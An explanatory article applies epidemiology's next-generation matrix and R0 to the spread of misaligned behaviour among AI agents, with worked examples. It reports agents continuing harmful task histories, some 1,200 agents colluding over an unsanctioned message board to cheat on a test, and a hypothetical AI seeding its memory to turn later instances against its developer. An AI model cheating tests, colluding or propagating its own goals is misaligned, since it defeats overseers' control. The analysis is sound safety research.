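# The next-generation matrix as a threshold for the spread of misaligned behaviour among AI agents

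## The reproduction number and what spreads between AI agents

The next-generation matrix is a tool from epidemiology for predicting whether an infection can cause an epidemic in a population with different types of individual. It is a square table with one row and one column for each type. Each entry is the average number of new infections in one type caused by one infected individual of the same or another type. Epidemiologists use the table to calculate the basic reproduction number, R0. An infection that arrives in a healthy population can grow into an epidemic if R0 is above one and dies out if it is below one. In 2026 several research groups applied the same calculation to AI agents that exchange messages, files and memories, treating behaviour that the agents' operators do not want as the infection.

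### Agents, sessions and channels

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory. The model reads its task and chooses an action, such as running a command or sending an email. The surrounding software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, called the agent's context, and the model then chooses its next action. A session is one continuous run of an agent with its own context, and copies of one model can run many sessions at once.

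*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) treats each session as the individual that can be infected. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Only the context changes, so one session can misbehave while another of the same model works normally. A session can also recover, but recovery does not make it permanently immune.

A channel is any route by which one session's output reaches another session's context. Agents send each other messages, read files that other agents wrote, consult persistent memory (notes that outlast the session in which an agent wrote them), and pick up unfinished task histories from other sessions. Memory and files can connect sessions that never run at the same time. Such channels are normal when agents work together. For example, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set swarms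 of agents to build a text-based fantasy game, each agent had its own virtual machine, but the whole swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

Some channels between agents are unplanned. Wu and colleagues examined 14 published set-ups for running and testing agents. In one, for the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, the default settings put separate containers (sealed-off software environments) on a common network, so a program in one container could read fresh data from another. The researchers supplied the network address, so the test did not show whether an agent would find the route unaided.

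### Originating a behaviour and adopting one

Misaligned behaviour is, roughly, conduct at odds with what an agent's developers and operators want from it. To count cases by something observable, Wu and colleagues track whether an agent proposes or carries out a prohibited action, such as fetching the restricted answers to a problem instead of solving it. This avoids having to settle what the agent wants. A session is a carrier if it currently shows the tracked behaviour and can pass it on, and susceptible if it does not show the behaviour but could after exposure.

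A channel can carry a goal as well as a plan or a half-finished job. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, an essay published in May 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described an imaginary AI that dislikes how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it writes a note into its long-term memory that inclines later instances towards the same concern. After enough rounds, the concern might be strong enough to motivate a move against the developer. The essay called the risk speculative, since nobody had yet seen a clear example. It argued for taking the risk seriously because an agent with a long-term goal has a reason to make later instances share that goal, while an agent with a bad habit confined to one task does not.

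An agent can start misbehaving on its own (spontaneous origination) or take the behaviour over from another agent (adoption). The adoption probability is the chance that an exposed susceptible agent becomes a carrier, and it can be far higher than the chance of origination. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 scenarios in which an agent had tools for both a harmful and a safe course of action. On ordinary tasks, four model configurations took the harmful course in 0 to 5% of runs. When the same models received a task history in which an earlier agent had investigated the matter and was about to take the harmful step, with the single instruction to continue, they carried out the harm in 40 to 95% of runs. This was 5 to 45 percentage points more than when they received the same harmful request directly.

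Each configuration ran each scenario once, so "0 to 5%" means at most one harmful run in twenty, and twenty runs are far too few to estimate the rate of a rare event. The researchers generated the histories with a model they had modified to weaken its refusals, so what agents pass to each other in practice may be less persuasive. The experiment also did not follow the behaviour to a third agent. Still, the gap is wide enough to justify keeping the distinction.

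In a large population of agents, even a behaviour that each agent rarely originates is likely to appear at least once. Suppose an agent originates some behaviour once in 10,000 decisions. Over 10,000 independent decisions, the chance of at least one case is about 63%, and a busy company's agents may make that many decisions very quickly. Whether the behaviour then becomes common depends on how readily other agents adopt it. Testing before release mostly samples fresh sessions, and Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that such tests can therefore miss a disposition that starts rare and becomes common only in use.

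Similar misbehaviour across many sessions does not prove contagion, though, because copies of one model working on similar tasks may each come up with the same shortcut independently. Greenblatt (2026) reported that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* takes the episode as a sign that when one instance becomes misaligned in context, others are likely to follow. That correlation could come from a shared disposition that the same situation triggers in each of them or from agents influencing each other, and only the influence belongs in a next-generation matrix.

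### R0 when all agents are alike

In a population of identical agents with almost no carriers, each carrier might expose ten susceptible agents before it recovers or its session ends. If each of those ten adopts the behaviour with probability 0.08, one carrier causes 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 new carriers on average, so R0 is 0.8. On average, a hundred carriers then produce 80 new ones, those 80 produce 64, and those 64 produce about 51. The spread ends after about 500 cases in all, including the original hundred.

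If the adoption probability rises by four percentage points, to 0.12, R0 becomes 1.2 and the spread grows instead of fading. A hundred carriers produce 120 new carriers in the first step, 144 in the second and about 173 in the third. The tenth step produces about 619.

Each of these steps is a generation. The initial carriers are generation zero, the agents they convert are generation one, and so on. Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010), in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*, compare a new infection to a birth, which makes R0 the growth factor from one generation to the next. R0 does not measure speed, because generations can differ in length. R0 could be 1.2 both when a generation lasts seconds, as it might among agents that message each other constantly, and when it lasts weeks, as it might if the behaviour stays in a memory file until a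 later session reads it.

R0 is also only an average. The model is a branching process, in which each carrier converts a random number of agents, independently of the other carriers. With ten contacts and an adoption probability of 0.12, a lone carrier has a 28% chance of converting nobody, and the chance that its whole line eventually dies out is about 66%. An R0 above one therefore means that a single carrier *can* start a self-sustaining spread, though in this example it usually fails to. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, make the same point about false claims that pass between agents. When R0 is below one, every line eventually dies out. The calculation also holds only near the start, because later more of the contacts are with agents that are already carriers.

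### Why a mixed population needs a matrix

Real systems contain agents with different roles, models and permissions. Suppose a system has two types, coordinators and workers. To use invented numbers, a coordinator with the behaviour passes it to 2.1 new agents on average, and a worker with the behaviour passes it to 0.9. If one agent in twenty is a coordinator, the population average is 0.96, which is below one and suggests that the behaviour will fade.

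The suggestion is wrong. To find out what happens one has to know who converts whom, and this is what the next-generation matrix, K, records:

| New carriers caused | by one coordinator | by one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinators | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Workers | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Each column adds up to the total for that type, 2.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the matrix by the current carriers gives the next generation. The new coordinators number 0.6 times the present coordinator carriers plus 0.2 times the present worker carriers, and the new workers number 1.5 times the coordinators plus 0.7 times the workers. Starting from a hundred worker carriers and repeating the multiplication gives:

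| Generation | Coordinators | Workers | Total | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | |
| 1 | 20 | 70 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 26 | 79 | 105 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 94.3 | 125.7 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 37.7 | 113.1 | 150.8 | 1.20 |

The total number of carriers falls at first, then climbs, and the growth factor settles at 1.2. Starting from a hundred coordinators, the total first jumps to 210, but within three generations the growth factor is again 1.2. The mix of carriers also settles, at one coordinator to three workers.

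A mix that the matrix enlarges or shrinks without changing its proportions is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the factor by which it grows or shrinks is the corresponding eigenvalue. This matrix has two eigenvalues, 1.2 and 0.1. Any starting group is a blend of the one-to-three mix, which is multiplied by 1.2 each generation, and a remainder, which shrinks to a tenth of its size each generation and is negligible after a few. The spectral radius, ρ(K), is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, here 1.2. It is the right definition of R0 for a mixed population because it is the long-run growth factor per generation.

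The average of 0.96 is wrong because it weights each type by its share of all agents rather than its share of carriers. Coordinators are 5% of agents but 25% of carriers once the mix of carriers has settled, so the correct average is 0.25 × 2.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.2. Epidemiologists likewise count the cases that a "typical" infected individual causes, where "typical" means typical of those who are infected.

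Neither type in the example could sustain the behaviour alone, since a coordinator converts only 0.6 coordinators and a worker only 0.7 workers. The behaviour spreads because coordinators and workers also convert each other. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) works through another invented two-class case with the same feature and a spectral radius of 1.092.

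An average can also overstate spread. *On the definition and the computation of the basic reproduction ratio R0* (Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Metz, 1990) uses the example of a disease that passes only between hosts and carriers such as mosquitoes. Suppose one infected person infects four mosquitoes and one infected mosquito infects 0.2 people. The mean is 2.1, well above the threshold of 1. But 100 human cases lead to 400 infected mosquitoes, which lead to only 80 human cases. Two generations multiply the number of cases by 0.8, so the growth factor per generation is the square root of 0.8, about 0.89, and the disease dies out. The eigenvalues are 0.89 and −0.89. The negative one reflects the alternation between species, and it is why the definition of the spectral radius uses absolute values.

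### From epidemiology to AI agents

The idea of R0 goes back to the early twentieth century, and George Macdonald built malaria models around a version of it in 1952. In 1990 Diekmann and colleagues settled how to define R0 when individuals differ, as the dominant eigenvalue of the operator that turns one generation of cases into the next. *Reproduction numbers and sub-threshold endemic equilibria for compartmental models of disease transmission* (van den Driessche and Watmough, 2002) gave a general way to build the next-generation matrix from the rates at which individuals infect others and change state, and proved that R0 = 1 is the threshold for a broad class of models. A recent review, *Structures of the Basic Reproduction Number R0 Across Compartmental Disease Models* (2026), calls this the most widely used method for such models.

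Researchers extended this approach to AI agents over a few months, starting with beliefs and preferences. In June, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) used a spectral radius to describe how unsupported claims persist in a group of agents. *Contagion Networks* (2026) did something similar for the preferences of AI evaluators, but its matrix includes each agent's full influence on itself, so any mutual influence pushes the radius above one and the usual threshold no longer applies. In July, Niu and colleagues derived a proper next-generation matrix for a false claim. By September, Wu and colleagues had derived one for unsafe behaviour, with different model families as the types.

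Writing the matrix down is easier than finding R0, which Wu and colleagues say has to be estimated for each deployment and cannot be read off a test of one handover. Some of the difficulty already existed in epidemiology, where the critique *The Failure of R0* observes that the modeller must judge which events count as new infections. It gives an example in which different choices yield different values of R0 but the same threshold at one. An analyst of AI agents faces that choice whenever a session hands its unfinished work to a successor, which could count as a new carrier or as a continuation of the old one. Unlike germs, agents may also learn from what they see and become easier or harder to convert. For any population of agents, the analyst therefore needs to establish both when one carrier can start a self-sustaining spread and how far a single number can be trusted as the test for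 it.

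## How the next-generation matrix is built and why its threshold holds

The entries of the matrices so far were given, but an analyst more often starts from how many agents a carrier of each type converts per day and how soon it stops being a carrier. The method of van den Driessche and Watmough computes K from these rates.

### From daily rates to a matrix

A single example can serve for every step. Networked agents can write messages and shared files. Tool agents are more isolated, but they read some of what the networked agents produce, and some of their own output travels back. Matsuoka invented this case, which is the one with a spectral radius of 1.092 mentioned earlier. The daily rates below are also invented, and they lead to Matsuoka's matrix. (Matsuoka puts sources in rows. Here they are in columns, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.)

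| Rate per day | for one networked carrier | for one tool carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Converts networked agents | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Converts tool agents | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Stops being a carrier | 1 | 2 |

The analyst begins by listing the states in which an agent counts as a carrier. Here there are two, one for each type. The list must also include any state in which an agent is not spreading the behaviour now but could spread it later without a new exposure. Diekmann and colleagues give an example in their 2010 paper, the cattle disease bovine viral diarrhoea. A cow that catches it early in pregnancy can recover and become immune, yet later give birth to an infected calf, so the recovered cow still counts as infected. An agent that has stopped misbehaving but left a note in its long-term memory is in a similar position. The equations alone don't determine which states belong on the list, so the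 analyst has to decide from knowledge of how the system works.

The next step is to linearise, which means simplifying the equations for the situation in which carriers are rare. Let x and y be the numbers of networked and tool carriers, and N₁ and N₂ the total numbers of networked and tool agents. The daily rates of change, x′ and y′, are:

x′ = (1 − x/N₁)(0.75x + 1.10y) − x

y′ = (1 − y/N₂)(0.40x + 0.90y) − 2y

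The factor 1 − x/N₁ is the share of networked agents that are still susceptible. Linearising replaces this factor with one, because it is almost one near the carrier-free state. When 1% of these agents are carriers, this overstates new conversions by about 1%.

The analyst then sorts what is left into two matrices. F holds the rates at which carriers create new carriers, which are the first two rows of the table. V holds every other change in the number of carriers, with departures as positive numbers. In the example, V has 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying F − V by the current numbers of carriers gives their rate of change. Diekmann and colleagues write T for F and Σ for −V, so their formula for the next-generation matrix has a minus sign. *The Basic Reproduction Number for Petri Net Models* sets the two notations side by side.

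The next-generation matrix is K = FV⁻¹, where V⁻¹ is the inverse of V. In this example, multiplying by V⁻¹ scales each column of F by the average time that a carrier of that type stays a carrier. A tool carrier converts 1.10 networked agents a day and stays a carrier for half a day on average, so it converts an average of 0.55 networked agents in total.

| New carriers caused | by one networked carrier | by one tool carrier |
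|---|---|---|
| Networked agents | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Tool agents | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The spectral radius of a next-generation matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is its larger eigenvalue, (a + d + √((a − d)² + 4bc))/2. Here it is (1.20 + √0.97)/2 ≈ 1.092, which is above 1, so the example is supercritical.

### Why the inverse of V measures time

Suppose all conversion stopped, so the number of carriers could only fall. A networked carrier stops being a carrier at a rate of 1 per day, so the chance that it is still one after t days is e^(−t). The area under that curve is the expected time it remains a carrier, which is 1 day. For a tool carrier the rate is 2 per day, so the chance is e^(−2t) and the expected time is half a day.

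With several states, the same calculation uses matrices. The expected numbers left after t days are e^(−Vt) times the initial numbers, and the integral of e^(−Vt) over all future time is V⁻¹. The entry in row i and column j of V⁻¹ is therefore the expected time that an agent starting in state j will spend in state i. F gives the rate of conversion in each state, so FV⁻¹ gives the expected number of conversions over the agent's whole time as a carrier.

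The inverse matters more when carriers move between states. Suppose that half of the tool carriers that leave their state receive wider permissions and become networked carriers instead of recovering. This move belongs in V because no further agent has adopted the behaviour, and it appears as an entry of −1 in the networked row and the tool column. V⁻¹ now shows that an agent that starts as a tool carrier spends, on average, half a day in that state and another half day as a networked carrier, since it has an even chance of spending a full day there. Its column in K rises from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.925 and 0.65 because the conversions it causes after the move also count, and ρ(K) rises to 1.31.

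The same device works for carriers whose influence changes over time. Van den Driessche and Watmough apply it to HIV, where the chance of transmission varies with the amount of virus in the body. They divide the infection into stages, and R0 becomes a sum with one term for each stage. Each term is the transmission rate in that stage, times the chance of reaching it, times the average time spent in it. An agent might likewise pass a behaviour on less readily as its context fills with other material.

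Adding infected states to a model does not always make K larger. The cattle model has four infected states, but a newly infected animal can start in only two of them, so K needs just two rows and two columns. The other two states still contribute to K through V⁻¹. Diekmann and colleagues call the matrix that keeps every infected state "the NGM with large domain" and prove that reducing it to the states where new infections start leaves the non-zero eigenvalues unchanged.

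### How a loop between types sustains the spread

As with the coordinators and workers earlier, neither type could keep the behaviour going alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below one. Whether they can keep it going together depends on the links between them.

The eigenvalues of a two-type matrix are the values of λ for which (a − λ)(d − λ) − bc is zero. At λ = 1 the expression equals (1 − a)(1 − d) − bc. For very large λ it is positive, so if it is negative at 1, it must cross zero somewhere above 1, and the spectral radius exceeds one. If it is positive at 1, both eigenvalues lie on the same side of 1. They add up to a + d, which is less than 2 when a and d are each below one, so both must lie below 1. For a and d below one, therefore:

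ρ(K) > 1 exactly when bc > (1 − a)(1 − d)

In the example, bc is 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22, which is greater than (1 − a)(1 − d) = 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375, so the links are strong enough to raise the matrix's largest eigenvalue above 1.

An argument in the 1990 paper by Diekmann and colleagues shows what the rule means. If we start with one networked carrier and follow only conversions from networked agent to networked agent, the expected number of carriers, including the first, is 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. The paper calls such a group a "clan". Each of the 4 members converts 0.40 tool agents on average, for a total of 1.6. Each of those starts a clan of tool agents with an expected size of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, which gives about 2.91 tool carriers. These convert an average of 0.55 networked agents each, or 1.6 in total, and each of those starts a new networked clan. One networked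 clan therefore leads, through the tool agents, to an expected 1.6 new ones. This number is bc divided by (1 − a)(1 − d), and the spread sustains itself when it is above one.

A one-way link cannot do this. If tool agents converted no networked agents, b would be zero and the eigenvalues would be 0.75 and 0.45. Networked agents could still convert any number of tool agents, which would add cases but not change the eigenvalues.

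### The threshold theorem and what it assumes

K describes spread from one generation to the next. The growth rate in real time is r, the largest real part among the eigenvalues of F − V. In the example, r is about 0.113 per day, so the number of carriers eventually doubles about every six days. Van den Driessche and Watmough proved that the carrier-free state is stable if ρ(K) is below one and unstable if it is above one. Stable means that a sufficiently small group of carriers dies away.

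Diekmann and colleagues proved in 2010 that ρ(K) − 1 and the growth rate r always have the same sign. Their proof divides every conversion rate in F by ρ(K), here 1.092, and leaves V unchanged. The new matrix has a spectral radius of exactly one, so some mix of carriers reproduces itself from one generation to the next. In real time, new carriers of each type then appear exactly as fast as old ones disappear, and r is zero. Raising conversion rates raises r, and lowering them lowers it. If ρ(K) was above one, restoring the original rates raises them, so r must be positive. If ρ(K) was below one, restoring them lowers them, so r must be negative. Diekmann and colleagues first prove this for populations in which every type can reach every other, directly or through intermediaries, and then extend it to other populations by a limiting argument. Their proof replaced one in a 2000 textbook that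 turned out to be incomplete.

Van den Driessche and Watmough's version rests on five assumptions:

- No flow of individuals is negative.
- Nobody can leave a state that is empty.
- New infections appear only in infected states.
- A population with no infection stays free of it.
- If new infections stopped, a population close to the infection-free state would return to it.

They also treat all individuals in a state as alike, assume that rates do not depend on how long an individual has been in that state, and require the rates to vary smoothly with the number of individuals in each state.

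Two of these conditions can fail for AI agents. The first is that a population without carriers stays that way, which fails if agents can develop the behaviour spontaneously. The usual remedy is to leave these originations out of F and treat them as arrivals from outside, so that the theorem applies to what happens after each arrival. The second is that carriers eventually disappear, which fails if an agent writes the behaviour into a shared memory that nobody ever clears and later sessions keep reading it. The expected time in that state is then infinite, so V has no inverse and K does not exist. An analyst would have to include a deletion process or limit the calculation to a fixed period.

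The theorem also applies only to small introductions. In some models, a large enough group of carriers can persist even when ρ(K) is below one. In many others, the threshold describes the whole course of the spread well. Rozan, Simoy and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks*, numerically solved the full equations for an infection that spreads over two networks at once. Starting with 0.1% of each group infected, they found the epidemic threshold at R0 = 1, as the next-generation matrix predicted.

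### New case or continuation

The carriers' growth rate depends only on F − V, so moving an event from one matrix to the other changes K but not the growth rate. An analyst has to choose which matrix to put the event in when a session hands its unfinished work to a successor.

Suppose a quarter of the networked carriers that stop each day hand their task to a new networked session, which continues the behaviour. In the table of rates above, each successor counts as a new case, and ρ(K) is 1.092. An analyst who instead counts the successor as the same carrier subtracts 0.25 from both the conversion rate, leaving 0.50, and the departure rate, leaving 0.75. A networked carrier then lasts 1.33 days on average and converts 0.67 networked agents and 0.53 tool agents, which raises ρ(K) to 1.111. The growth rate stays at 0.113 per day because nothing about the agents has changed.

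The difference can be larger. Van den Driessche and Watmough use a model of tuberculosis in which people are first exposed and then infectious, and failed treatment returns some infectious people to the exposed state. In an example with invented numbers, half of exposed people become infectious, 40% of infectious people return to the exposed state, and one spell of infectiousness causes 2.4 infections. An exposed person then has 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.625 infectious spells on average and so causes 1.5 infections. If the analyst also counts each failed treatment as a new infection, the figure is 0.5 × (2.4 + 0.4) = 1.4. If the analyst counts the step from exposed to infectious as a new infection as well, the figure is the square root of 1.4, about 1.18.

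All three versions pass one at the same point, but van den Driessche and Watmough accept only 1.5 as the basic reproduction number, because a failed treatment infects nobody new. The right convention is less obvious for agents. A researcher estimating how many sessions will misbehave may count successors as new cases, while one estimating how many separate tasks the behaviour will reach may not. Two published values of R0 for agents are therefore comparable only if the researchers counted the same events, since a change in the convention could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the agents.

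### The early mix of carriers

The threshold relies on ρ(K) being an actual growth factor, which the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees because K has no negative entries. By this theorem, the spectral radius of such a matrix is itself an eigenvalue and has an eigenvector with no negative entries, which can therefore represent numbers of agents. For matrices in general, the eigenvalues of largest magnitude can all be negative or complex, and their eigenvectors can contain negative numbers.

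If every type can reach every other, all the entries of that eigenvector are positive, and only one mix of types keeps the same proportions from one generation to the next. If some power of K also has no zero entries, every other eigenvalue is strictly smaller in absolute value, so any starting group settles into that mix. The example meets both conditions, and each new generation settles at 62% networked agents and 38% tool agents.

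In the growing phase, about 75% of the carriers present at any moment are networked, because networked carriers remain carriers for twice as long. (This mix is the leading eigenvector of F − V.) Someone counting conversions in the logs would therefore disagree with someone counting the agents currently misbehaving about which type matters more, though both counts are correct.

If some types of agent cannot pass the behaviour to others, even indirectly, its spread also depends on where it starts. Suppose networked agents could sustain the behaviour among themselves but never read anything from tool agents, and tool agents could not sustain it alone. Then ρ(K) would be above one, but a behaviour that started in a tool agent would die out. Diekmann and colleagues noted in 1990 that R0 above one guarantees growth from any introduction only when the types are suitably connected.

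### The chance that a spread dies out

The equations so far describe averages, but chance matters more when there are only one or two carriers. To account for it, the branching process from the one-type case can be extended to several types. According to *Reproduction numbers for epidemic models with households and other social structures*, this process has some chance of surviving forever in a suitably connected population if and only if R0 is above one.

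To find that chance in the example, let q₁ be the probability that the line of a single networked carrier eventually dies out, and q₂ the same for a tool carrier. Consider the next thing that happens to a networked carrier. It can stop being a carrier (rate 1), convert a networked agent (rate 0.75) or convert a tool agent (rate 0.40), and these rates add up to 2.15. After a conversion there are two carriers, and both of their lines have to die out. The same reasoning applies to a tool carrier, whose rates add up to 4. This gives two equations:

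q₁ = (1 + 0.75q₁² + 0.40q₁q₂) / 2.15

q₂ = (2 + 1.10q₁q₂ + 0.90q₂²) / 4

Setting both probabilities to one always solves the equations. When ρ(K) is above one, there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one. Here q₁ is 0.911 and q₂ is 0.923. A single networked carrier has only a 9% chance of starting a lasting spread, even though the system is above the threshold. With ten independent networked carriers the chance is 60%, and with fifty it is 99%. A system above the threshold can therefore go through many introductions before one takes off, so an operator who has seen a few cases die out has learned little about whether ρ(K) is above or below one.

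These figures depend on how much carriers' lifetimes vary, as well as on K. The equations assume that a carrier is equally likely to stop at any moment, however long it has lasted. *Assortativity and the Probability of Epidemic Extinction*, which models influenza among children and adults in the same way, makes a similar assumption for convenience and concedes that "its realism is dubious". If instead every networked carrier lasted exactly one day and every tool carrier exactly half a day, K would be the same, but the chance of a lasting spread from one networked carrier would be 17%. Variable lifetimes make extinction more likely because many carriers stop before converting any other agent, while a few convert a large number.

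Carriers also have to act independently. *Modelling the Effects of Treatment Failure on the Minor Outbreak Duration* (2026) states the standard condition that infected individuals of the same type each produce a random number of new cases, independently and with the same probabilities. AI agents may well violate it. Matsuoka points to shared models behind the agents, correlated credentials and defenders who adapt. If ten carriers run on one model and try to convert ten other copies of it with the same message, the attempts may mostly succeed or mostly fail together. The behaviour then has closer to one independent chance to spread than ten, so the 60% above is too high.

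### How many cases to expect below the threshold

When ρ(K) is below one, every line dies out, and K can be used to calculate how many agents are reached before that happens. One carrier leads on average to the numbers of new carriers in its column of K in the first generation, its column of K² in the second, and so on. Adding the generations gives I + K + K² + … = (I − K)⁻¹, where the identity matrix I counts the original carrier. Each column of (I − K)⁻¹ sums to the expected total number of carriers that one carrier of that type leads to, including itself. With one type, this total is 1/(1 − R0), which is why a hundred carriers with an R0 of 0.8 led to about 500 cases.

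The example has to become subcritical before the formula applies. Lowering all four conversion rates by the same percentage gives:

| Conversion rates lower by | ρ(K) | Expected total from one networked carrier | Expected total from one tool carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.983 | 62.9 | 54.0 |
| 20% | 0.874 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 0.546 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Just below the threshold, a single carrier still leads to dozens of others on average, so moving from 1.01 to 0.99 makes little immediate difference. Going from a 10% to a 20% reduction cuts the expected total more than sevenfold. Outcomes also vary widely around these averages. In the 20% case, if carriers are equally likely to stop at any moment, a networked carrier has a 52% chance of converting nobody, so the average of 8.3 comes largely from a minority of longer chains. The shape of the communication network can make these rare large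 outbreaks even larger.

The same column sums also give the effect of spontaneous origination. In the 20% case, if one networked agent a day originates the behaviour, there will be about 8.3 new carriers a day in the long run, and about 7 carriers at any given moment. The behaviour persists even though the system is subcritical, so persistence alone does not show that ρ(K) is above one.

Software can return a result from the formula even when that result is meaningless. In the original, supercritical example, the inverse of I − K exists, but all its entries are negative. The sum that the inverse is supposed to equal grows without limit, so the result can't be read as a number of cases.

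### Final size, timing and harm

Once susceptible agents become scarcer, how far a supercritical spread goes depends on what happens to agents after they recover, which the spectral radius does not reflect. Suppose the example has equal numbers of networked and tool agents. If recovered agents can adopt the behaviour again, the full equations settle with about 11% of networked agents and 4% of tool agents as carriers at any one time. If recovered agents were permanently immune, K would be the same, but the behaviour would pass through in a single wave, reaching about 19% of networked agents and 12% of tool agents before it disappeared.

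ρ(K) also does not determine how fast the behaviour spreads, since generations can differ in length. If every rate in F and V were ten times higher, K would be the same, but the number of carriers would double in under 15 hours instead of six days.

K counts carriers regardless of what they do, so its spectral radius does not measure harm. A harmless quirk of phrasing could have a spectral radius of 3, while a habit of deleting backups could have one of 0.5 and still do serious damage in the two or three agents it reaches. Matsuoka adds that a single release or broadcast can give many agents the same behaviour at once. K does not include these cases because the agents did not get the behaviour from other carriers. A faulty update could turn a thousand agents into carriers even if agents hardly spread the behaviour among themselves.

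## Next-generation matrices written for AI agents

An analyst building K for AI agents has to decide where in the system the infection sits, whereas an epidemiologist building K for measles already knows what an infected person is. That choice determines how long a carrier lasts and what counts as recovery. Researchers have located the infection in the context of a running session, in the files an agent keeps between sessions, and in the model's weights.

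### What counts as a carrier

Wu and colleagues locate the misaligned behaviour in a session's context, so a session recovers when it corrects its own behaviour or when an operator quarantines or resets it.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured infection in agents' stored memory instead. It studied ideas and goals that lead the agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one set-up, six agents shared a coding project and each could keep notes in a memory file. At the end, the researchers warned every agent that its context was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to write in the file. A language model then graded the file from 0 to 3 for how strongly it advocated the idea, and only a 3 counted as an infection. An agent infected in this way stays infected after it loses its context, and it recovers only if someone edits or deletes the file.

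*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats models and collections of training data as two populations that contaminate each other. The contagion is machine-written text that makes later models worse, not misaligned behaviour, but the carrier is a set of weights, and a model recovers through retraining on clean data. In the baseline scenario, 6% of contaminated models are retrained cleanly each month and 3% are retired, so a model stays contaminated for about 11 months on average.

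| The infection sits in | It lasts | Recovery means |
|---|---|---|
| Context | At most as long as the session | Self-correction, quarantine or reset |
| Stored memory | Until the entry goes | Editing or deleting the file |
| Weights | Until the next clean training run | Retraining or retirement |

An analyst who tracks infected sessions but ignores memory files can miss most of the spread. Suppose that an agent runs one session after another, that the behaviour survives in its memory file from each session to the next with probability 0.95, and that each infected session plants the behaviour in 0.06 other agents' files on average. An infected file then lasts for 20 sessions on average and infects 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 other files, so the behaviour can spread. An analyst who looked only at single sessions would count 0.06 new carriers per carrier and conclude that the behaviour will die out. Counting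 sessions also gives a value above 1 if the agent's own next session is included, since 0.95 + 0.06 = 1.01.

The analyst must also choose a cut-off for counting an agent as compromised, and the entries of K depend on that choice as well as on the agents. Matsuoka counts only "durably compromised" agents, which excludes a session that follows one bad instruction but does not retain it. The memory-file test also excludes agents that pass on an idea without saving it. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' trials with an idea about AI welfare, DeepSeek V3.2 did not write to its memory, apparently because it was not capable enough. The test therefore could not have counted it as a carrier, even if it had repeated the idea to other agents in messages.

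### A false claim: the matrix of Niu and colleagues

Niu and colleagues follow one false claim that an outsider can check. They assign states from the record of messages, so nobody has to establish what an agent believes:

- A *susceptible* agent has neither the claim nor a correction of it in its active record.
- An *exposed* agent has received the claim but has not asserted it or passed it on.
- An *infectious* agent asserts the claim, uses it or passes it on as true.
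- A *corrected* agent has explicitly rejected the claim and still has the correction available.

Every agent is a type of its own, so K has one row and one column per agent. The agents move between states at these rates:

| Symbol | What happens at this rate |
|---|---|
| T_ij | Infectious agent j exposes agent i |
| σ_i | Agent i, once exposed, adopts the claim |
| ν_i | Agent i, once exposed, rejects the claim before repeating it |
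| γ_i | Agent i, once infectious, accepts a correction |
| η_i | Agent i, while susceptible, verifies the matter in advance and becomes corrected |
| ω_i | Agent i loses its correction and becomes susceptible again |

(The paper has v for the rate of advance verification. Here it is η, which is easier to tell from ν.)

The derivation begins with the state in which nobody holds the claim. Agents still move between susceptible and corrected, because some of them verify in advance and some lose their corrections. If s_i is the chance that agent i is susceptible, the two flows balance when η_i s_i = ω_i(1 − s_i), which gives

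s_i⁰ = ω_i / (η_i + ω_i)

Now let a few agents have the claim. With e_i and x_i for the chances that agent i is exposed or infectious, the linearised equations are:

e_i′ = s_i⁰ Σ_j T_ij x_j − (σ_i + ν_i) e_i

x_i′ = σ_i e_i − γ_i x_i

Only the term with T_ij creates new cases, so only that term goes into F. The step from exposed to infectious goes into V because it changes the stage of an existing case. An agent j that has just heard the claim becomes infectious with probability σ_j/(σ_j + ν_j) and then stays infectious for 1/γ_j on average. During that time it exposes agent i at the rate T_ij, and agent i is susceptible with probability s_i⁰. Multiplying these gives the (i, j) entry of FV⁻¹, which is the expected number of new exposures of agent i caused by one exposed agent j.

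Niu and colleagues prefer to count from one infectious agent to the next. The chance of adoption then belongs to the agent that receives the claim and not to the one that sends it. The eigenvalues are the same, because a line of transmission passes through one adoption per generation wherever the count starts. The result is

K = PTΓ⁻¹, with entries K_ij = s_i⁰ × σ_i/(σ_i + ν_i) × T_ij × 1/γ_j

P is a diagonal matrix that holds the first two factors, and Γ is a diagonal matrix of the correction rates. The factors in P describe the receiving agent, and 1/γ_j describes the sending agent.

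In an invented example, agent j exposes agent i three times an hour and stays infectious for half an hour, which makes 1.5 exposures. If agent i verifies in advance at a rate of 0.1 per hour and loses corrections at 0.3 per hour, it is susceptible with probability 0.75. If it rejects the claim three times as fast as it adopts it, it adopts the claim with probability 0.25. The matrix entry is 1.5 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.28.

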